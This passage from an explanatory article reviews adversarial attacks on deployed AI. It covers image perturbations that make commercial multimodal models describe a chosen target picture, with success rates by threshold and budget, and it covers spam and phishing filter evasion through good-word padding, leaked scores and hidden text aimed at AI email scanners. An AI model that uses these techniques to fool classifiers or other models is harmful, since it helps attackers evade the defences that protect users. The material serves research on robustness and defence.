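In the first method, people write a few keywords for each target picture, such as "kid, eating, cake". A language model then checks which of them, or words of similar meaning, occur in the description. "A child holding a cake" matches two of the three, enough to pass a threshold of one half but not the strictest threshold, which requires all of them. Some matches at the loosest threshold, at least one keyword, are coincidences. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on three new commercial models, an older attack that almost never succeeded when measured by the second method still matched a keyword in 13% to 17% of pictures.

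For the second, the attacked model describes both the altered picture and the target picture, and another language model rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues counted a score above 0.3 as success. Yet their instructions to the judging model assign scores of 0.3 to 0.5 to descriptions that share a general theme but are not highly similar. On 1,000 pictures, M-Attack's success rate depended heavily on this choice:

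| Similarity threshold | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 86.8% | 76.3% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 61.4% | 44.4% | 5.5% |
| 0.7 | 39.9% | 28.4% | 3.1% |
| 0.8 | 23.4% | 15.0% | 1.7% |
| 0.9 | 5.6% | 2.2% | 0.5% |

The success rate of over 90% in the paper's subtitle holds for a set of 100 pictures at the loosest threshold. The strictest threshold is too harsh because it requires nearly identical meaning, and even two fair descriptions of one picture may differ more than that. Under the scoring instructions, only descriptions with the same subject score 0.5 or higher, so a fair reading of the GPT-4o result is between 40% and 61%. That is still far above the result for AnyAttack, the strongest earlier method, whose success rate on GPT-4o fell from 41.9% at a threshold of 0.3 to 8.2% at 0.5.

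Later work shows the same sensitivity to the threshold. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) tested six closed models at a threshold of 0.8. M-Attack succeeded on 2.1% to 22.4% of pictures, and the paper's own method on 17.7% to 54.3%. A success rate for a free-text attack therefore means little without its threshold, as does one for an image classifier without its perturbation budget.

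### Success rates on commercial models

The main tests, in 2025, used 100 pairs of pictures and an L∞ budget of 16 brightness levels out of 255, twice the usual budget for CIFAR-10. At the 0.3 threshold, M-Attack succeeded on 95% of pictures with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 and 78% with Gemini 2.0 Flash, but only 37% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 29% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Zhao and colleagues have since revised their paper to cover much newer models. The first three columns of results use the 0.3 threshold, and the last column gives the share of descriptions that matched every keyword.

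| Model | M-Attack, 100 pairs | M-Attack-V2, 100 pairs | M-Attack-V2, 1,000 pairs | M-Attack-V2, all keywords, 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% | 53% | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% | 52% | 16% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 76% | 61% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% | not tested | 48% |
| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 98% | 97% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 95% | 88% | 35% |

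The results for 1,000 pairs are the most reliable. Across several runs of M-Attack-V2 in the paper with the same settings on 100 pairs, the success rate on GPT-6 Luna was 58%, 72% and 76% in three of the runs, and the rate on GPT-6 Astra ranged from 60% to 69%. A ten-point gap between two methods on 100 pairs may therefore be chance, though M-Attack-V2 also outperforms M-Attack on the GPT-6 models when tested on 1,000 pairs.

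Comparisons between rival methods need similar care. Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, filter the gradient so that coarse patterns outweigh fine ones, which tend to be specific to one encoder. They used 1,000 pairs and a stricter threshold of 0.5, and report beating M-Attack-V2 by 10.0% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by 12.3% on the larger Claude Opus 4.6. But they turned off M-Attack-V2's use of additional target pictures to keep to one per attack. Its designers list that feature as one of the two main sources of the method's strength.

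### Smaller budgets, compression and purification

The attacks weaken quickly as the budget shrinks. At 8 levels, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 44% to 51% of pictures with the three GPT-6 models. At 4 levels, it succeeded on 13% to 20% with those models and 20% with Gemini 3.8 Flash, but still 57% with Grok 4.7.

People can also sometimes see alterations made with a budget of 16. Zhao and colleagues showed people a mixture of altered and unaltered pictures and asked them to identify the altered ones. At a budget of 16, the participants recognised 42% of the altered pictures and wrongly suspected 2% of the unaltered ones. At a budget of 8, the figures were 27% and 7%. Someone who was not looking for alterations would probably notice fewer.

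A provider might hope that ordinary image processing would remove the perturbation, as JPEG compression removed most of the finely tuned ones in 2016. It barely affects M-Attack-V2, perhaps because the search already crops and enlarges the picture at every step. Purification, in which a program adds noise to the picture and an image generator then removes it, works much better:

| Treatment before the model sees the picture | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 |
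|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 67% | 97% |
| JPEG compression | 97% | 68% | 82% |
| Light purification | 72% | 20% | 56% |
| Strong purification | 7% | 6% | 8% |

Strong purification comes close to generating a new picture, so it may also remove details that an honest user wants described. An attacker who accounted for the purifier when altering the picture might succeed more often, as attackers did against several image defences in 2018.

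Extra reasoning gives little protection. M-Attack succeeded on 94% of pictures with OpenAI's o1. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 98% with o3 and on 96% to 100% with GPT-5 across three levels of reasoning effort. In some cases o3 detected something odd in the picture, zoomed in on it, and still described the target. Li and colleagues suggest that the reasoning happens only in text, after the encoder has misread the picture.

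### Newer models are not always harder to fool

OpenAI's models have become much more resistant to M-Attack, whose success rate fell from 98% on GPT-5 to 40% on GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's models have become much less resistant, with the rate rising from 37% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The budget was the same throughout. A different language model judged the newer results, so the exact size of these changes is uncertain, but they are probably too large to come from the judge alone.

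The improvement at OpenAI may have begun earlier in its smaller models. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) used a different attack, in which both a picture and its caption are altered and the model is asked whether they match. The attack succeeded about 69% of the time on GPT-4.1 Nano and GPT-4.1 Mini, but only 33% on GPT-5 Nano and 47% on GPT-5 Mini. The full GPT-5 nevertheless had almost no resistance to M-Attack, so results for one attack or model size are weak evidence about another.

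Low success can also mean that the attacker chose the wrong substitutes. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, pictures made on one pair of encoders fooled GPT-4o 94% of the time and Claude 3.7 only 6%, while pictures made on another pair, with larger patches, fooled them 79% and 70% of the time. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* reports a similar pattern in a preliminary test, where success fell from 82% on a CLIP encoder to 45% on SigLIP and 39% on InternVL's encoder. M-Attack-V2 originally used only CLIP encoders as substitutes, and adding two models of other kinds raised its success on the GPT-6 models by 7 to 14 points, to between 73% and 83%. Part of GPT-6's resistance may therefore come from having an encoder that differs from the public ones, which would protect it only until someone finds a closer substitute.

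The newest models in these tests were released in September 2026 and include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5. In October, Jia and colleagues published another method, which also simulates changes in exposure and colour. They report that it beats earlier attacks on closed models, but the commercial models they name, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, are older. None of these studies gives a success rate for a model released after September. Companies also update existing models, so the rates for the September models may already have changed.

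## Email and phishing filters

Email filters have faced financially motivated attackers for more than two decades. A spammer can send millions of messages, find out which ones get through and change the next batch, while the operator retrains the filter in response. The spammer also has far more freedom than the attacker in most image experiments, because spam only has to deliver its advertisement or link and doesn't have to resemble a particular original.

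### Harmless words that lower a spam score

Many spam filters of the early 2000s were naive Bayes classifiers, which learn from labelled mail how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate messages. In simplified form, such a filter adds up one weight per word:

score = ln(P(spam)/P(legitimate)) + sum over the words of ln(P(word | spam)/P(word | legitimate))

P(word | spam) is the share of spam messages that contain the word. Words that are commoner in spam have positive weights, and words that are commoner in legitimate mail have negative ones. Suppose that half of all mail is spam, which makes the first term zero, and that the filter blocks any message scoring above 1. A spam message containing "winner" and "refund" picks up three harmless words:

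| Word | Share of spam containing it | Share of legitimate mail containing it | Weight | Score so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| winner | 8% | 0.5% | +2.77 | 2.77 |
| refund | 4% | 1% | +1.39 | 4.16 |
| meeting | 1% | 5% | −1.61 | 2.55 |
| attached | 2% | 6% | −1.10 | 1.45 |
| Thursday | 0.5% | 2% | −1.39 | 0.06 |

The filter would have blocked the original message, which scores 4.16, but it lets through the padded one, which scores 0.06. The attack has an L0 limit, which here restricts the number of words added. People in the email business often call this padding "Bayesian poisoning", although it is evasion unless the filter later trains on the padded message.

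Spammers have difficulty knowing which words to add. Paul Graham, a programmer who helped to popularise Bayesian filters, argued in 2002 that the most innocent words are the names of the recipient's friends and the terms the recipient uses at work, which a spammer cannot know. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) describes two attacks he tested in 2004 on POPFile, a Bayesian filter. When he added random words to a short spam message, only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. He then put a remote image in each message to learn whether the message had arrived, and trained a second filter on the results. After sending 10,000 messages to one user, he had a small set of words that could get a spam message through. He considered this attack impractical, and a mail program that doesn't load remote images stops it.

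Adding random words to spam can make a filter more likely to catch it. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek found that spammers had already padded so much of their mail with random words that the average dictionary word had become a sign of spam. In the small filter above, a word that occurs in 0.02% of spam and 0.01% of legitimate mail would raise the score by 0.69.

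### How many words it takes

Lowd and Meek trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter, which is a form of logistic regression, on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Both filters add up weights, but the maximum entropy filter chooses them to predict the labels as well as possible. They set both filters to block 10% of legitimate mail, a high rate that they attributed partly to users' labelling mistakes. They then rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam scored exactly 1 above the threshold. Adding a word with a weight of −0.01 therefore lowers that message's score by a hundredth of the amount needed to get it through.

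An attacker with no access to the filter can compare public texts, such as news articles, with a public archive of spam and pick words that are much more common in the ordinary texts. An attacker who can send test messages does better. Starting with one legitimate message and one spam message, the attacker changes one word at a time until the label flips, which yields a message that the filter only just labels as spam. Any single word that changes this message's label to legitimate is a "good word". A longer version of the search also ranks the good words by weight.

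| Attack | Test messages sent | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words from public texts | none | 112 | 149 |
| First good words found | 3,083 and 4,262 | 59 | 20 |
| Best good words | 61,982 and 68,987 | 29 | 9 |

These are the numbers of words needed to get half of the blocked spam past each filter. The first row makes the attack look easier than it is, because the best source of words for one filter was the worst for the other. With words from news articles, an attacker needed 112 against naive Bayes but would have needed 735 against the maximum entropy filter.

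The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes when nobody was attacking it. But it gave some words very large weights, so an attacker who found those words needed only a few of them to get spam past the filter. When Lowd and Meek trained it with a stronger penalty on large weights, each attack needed 60% to 100% more words, though naive Bayes was still harder to fool.

They also considered how many test messages are worth sending. Sending 100,000 is reasonable if the resulting list gets 10 million emails delivered, but even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

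Lowd and Meek found that retraining was the only effective defence. With up to 100 added words, the strongest attack got over 99.9% of previously blocked spam past the maximum entropy filter. After retraining on attacked messages, the filter blocked within 0.2% of what it had blocked originally. However, the test used words from the lists the filter had just trained on, so it gives little evidence of how the filter would perform against new words. Lowd and Meek wrote that they assumed and hoped operators could retrain faster than spammers could find new lists.

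They decided against looking for strings of unrelated words, because a spammer could copy ordinary paragraphs that contained many good words.

### The scores in Proofpoint's headers

In 2019 security researchers showed that Proofpoint Email Protection, a product that screens companies' mail, exposed its spam scores in email headers, the technical information that travels with each message. An attacker could collect the scores, train a copy of the model, and use what they learned from the copy to write emails that scored better, according to NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, the entry for this flaw in a US government database of vulnerabilities.

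An outsider could obtain the scores from the headers of returned messages. According to Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), if a customer's system accepted mail for an address that did not exist, a server behind the filter could return the message to its sender with the headers attached.

In the small filter above, a score gives an attacker much more information than a verdict. An attacker who sends the two-word spam with and without "meeting" learns nothing from the verdicts, because the filter blocks both versions. With the scores, 4.16 and 2.55, the attacker can subtract one from the other to get the word's exact weight. For a purely additive filter with n words, the attacker can work out every weight and the constant from the scores of n + 1 suitable messages. A real filter may combine its features in more complicated ways, so the researchers trained a substitute, as others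 had done with hosted image classifiers.

Proofpoint disputed how much the flaw mattered. The scores came from an older spam engine that most customers used with a newer one, which updated its model in real time and separately for each recipient. The company also said that the modelled score was an intermediate value that did not directly determine whether a message was blocked, and that the engine was not used to detect viruses. It rated the flaw 3.7 out of 10, a low rating, but acknowledged that all versions of Email Protection were affected.

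Proofpoint's response included no announced change to the model. The company recommended that customers reject mail for nonexistent recipients, which closes the route through which scores had leaked, and explained how they could also remove the scores from the headers. Removing them did not weaken the filter, but customers could no longer use the headers to see how it had scored their mail.

Proofpoint had an interest in playing the flaw down, but its point about updating agrees with the retraining results from 2005. A copied model is useful only while the original keeps the weaknesses the attacker found. Frequent updates help if they remove those weaknesses. Proofpoint said it updated its spam rules every five minutes, but that doesn't show that the updates removed them. Neither NIST's description nor Proofpoint's response mentions a criminal campaign that used the method.

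### Padding that the recipient never sees

Spammers no longer need to put stray words where the reader can see them, because an email's formatting can hide text while leaving it in the source that a filter processes. In *Prompt injection attacks don't look like what you're seeing in social media* (May 2026), Bertiger and Wescott described two phishing emails sent to their employer, the email security company Sublime Security. One posed as a cloud storage renewal and contained hidden text from a real Adidas newsletter. The other posed as a health insurance notice and contained a passage from a romance novel.

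Bertiger and Wescott call this indirect prompt injection, a term for text planted in material that an AI model will process. The hidden text was there to make the whole message look more like legitimate mail and gave no instructions, so it is closer to the version of the good word attack with copied paragraphs that Lowd and Meek had foreseen. Attempts to order a model to ignore its instructions made up less than 1% of the prompt injection that the company saw. Sublime Security's *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* describes an email of that kind, with text addressed to AI scanners.

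Sublime's system caught both padded emails by relying on signs that the padding left in place, such as the imitation of a brand, urgent language, suspicious links and a sender who had never written before. Bertiger and Wescott say that rich padding might change the verdict on a message with few other bad signs, but Wescott told IT Brew, a news outlet for IT staff, "We did not see it work." He had first noticed the tactic about three months before the interview and had seen a few dozen distinct cases that week.

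That is weak evidence either way. A security company writes about the emails it catches, and a padded email that slipped past it would be much harder to find. Attackers may also keep using a tactic that rarely works if it takes almost no effort.

Other reports from 2025 and 2026 show that hidden text is common. *Too salty to handle*, by the security group Cisco Talos, found it widely used in malicious email. *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, reports that the security company Barracuda counted more than a million phishing emails with hidden harmless text. The entry's summary is AI-generated and does not represent the OECD's official view. Barracuda had to identify these emails to count them, so the number is a better measure of how common the tactic is than of how often it succeeds.

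A filter can treat hidden text as suspicious in itself, but some honest senders hide text too. Microsoft (2026) had this problem with a rule its analysts wrote to detect instructions to AI systems concealed with invisible characters. An early version matched the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which computers store using the same characters. After the analysts tuned the rule, it unexpectedly matched phishing emails on financial themes that used the characters to get past filters. Matches rose sharply on 9 February 2026.

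### What the phishing pages looked like

None of these criminals appears to have computed a gradient. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023, first posted in December 2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked for real attackers who had. They found none in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. They then obtained data from a security company that used a deep-learning detector to screen websites for phishing.

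In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 pages, which the company passed to human analysts. The vast majority of the phishing pages among them had confused the detector because they were unlike anything in its training data. Two of the researchers examined 100 of the others and tried to work out how each had confused the detector. They attributed the confusion to a blurred logo on 23 pages, cropping on 20 and a patterned background on 8, according to the tally reprinted in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024). These tricks are decades old and need no knowledge of the model.

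The analysts saw only pages that left the detector undecided, so the sample excludes any page the detector confidently passed as harmless. A computed attack would be most likely to appear among those excluded pages, because a well-optimised page might make the detector confidently wrong, as FGSM did with the maxout network.

However, *Towards Web Phishing Detection Limitations and Mitigation* (2022) supports the same conclusion with a different sample. It examined 13,000 phishing pages aimed at customers of major brands and traced successful evasion to causes such as hosting the page on a reputable service, imitating the structure of harmless pages, and showing the phishing content only after the visitor clicked on something. An attacker can do all of this without modelling the detector.

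A phishing page has to fool a person as well as a detector, so crude changes that evade the detector could still fail. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, tested people on real pages that had evaded a deployed detector. Some of the pages fooled most participants, so subtler changes to those pages would have gained the attacker little.

Apruzzese and colleagues give two further reasons why attackers might not bother with gradients. One is that getting past a single model may not be enough. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, and the early ones block attacks that depend on many attempts. Deep learning is used mainly in the last layer, which few events reach. The system's response is also delayed, so an attacker may not learn which message or layer caused it.

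The other reason is the attacker's own time. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a hidden detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing and used no adversarial machine learning. A criminal might well prefer the faster approach even if it takes more queries, yet most research measures an attack's efficiency in queries. Of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning that the researchers found at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort.

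### Is a small change the right thing to test?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, had already made a more basic objection. Ian Goodfellow, who introduced FGSM, was one of them. They argued that the usual test, in which an attacker receives a random input and may change it only within a small norm, describes hardly any real attacker. They sorted attackers by what they are free to submit:

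| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes that nobody can detect | no convincing case found |
| A given input with any changes that preserve its content | a pirated broadcast of a boxing match |
| Anything that looks genuine to a person | a disguise worn past face recognition and guards |
| Anything that carries the required content | spam or malware |
| Anything at all | an object that unlocks a stolen phone |

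A spammer composes the message from scratch, and someone streaming a pirated boxing match can crop the picture without putting viewers off, so neither has a reason to make changes too small to notice. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product where an attacker would need such small changes and found none. They were equally sceptical about altered stop signs, since anyone who wants a car to miss a sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. A defence against tiny changes doesn't prevent either attack, and it may make the classifier worse at reading ordinary signs.

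They explicitly exempt from their criticism some of the older work on spam, in which a limit on the number of changed words had a realistic justification. They also emphasize the order in which attacker and defender act. A spam filter's operator can collect last week's attacks and train on them, so a defence that would fail against an adaptive attack may still be worth having.

### The case for computed attacks

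A system that copes with the blurred logos attackers use now may fail when they change their methods. Athalye and colleagues concluded from the failed image defences that a defence has to withstand future attacks as well as existing ones. Past criminal behaviour is a poor guide to future attacks.

If a spam filter scores messages by adding up word weights, its operator can calculate the minimum number of words an attacker must add to get a blocked message through. In Lowd and Meek's naive Bayes filter, the word that lowered the spam score most had a weight of −0.1329, and the median blocked spam was 1 above the threshold. Since 1/0.1329 is about 7.5, even an attacker who knew every weight would have to add at least eight words to that message. In the maximum entropy filter, the lowest weight was −0.6346, so the minimum is only two words. An operator could use these figures to compare the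 filters before any spammer had attacked either one.

Deep networks seldom allow such exact calculations, but the results of a strong gradient attack are also relevant to attackers who never compute a gradient. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes such an attacker, who runs much the same search using random trials instead of the gradient. The gradient finds the important positions faster, but random trials may also find some of them, given enough time.

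All of these guarantees and tests assume that the attacker makes only certain kinds of change. The eight-word minimum no longer holds if the spammer also removes incriminating words or puts the advertisement in a picture. Limits on word changes or pixel values don't cover attacks like the phishing campaign that Microsoft's *AI vs. AI* (2025) describes. The campaign, detected on 18 August 2025, came from a small business's compromised email account and carried an attachment disguised as a PDF. The sender's and recipient's addresses matched, and the real targets were in a hidden field.

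It is also hard to tell from a phishing page how the attacker made it. A logo may be blurred because the attacker guessed that blurring would help, because a search program chose the blur, or because the image file was poor. Apruzzese and colleagues call proof of the method a *probatio diabolica*, a legal term for evidence nearly impossible to produce, since only the attacker could confirm it. They accept that real attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it yet, and they call for forensic methods to detect it.

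*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detectors, states that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade one. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this and adds no new search, so it doesn't strengthen their finding. Still, the known cases all point towards simple methods, and an attacker who can get past a filter with a blurred logo has little reason to try anything more elaborate. Operators with limited money have good grounds to deal with hidden text, unfamiliar pages and leaked scores first. That reasoning weakens as filters get better at stopping simple tricks, because computed attacks then become worth the effort.
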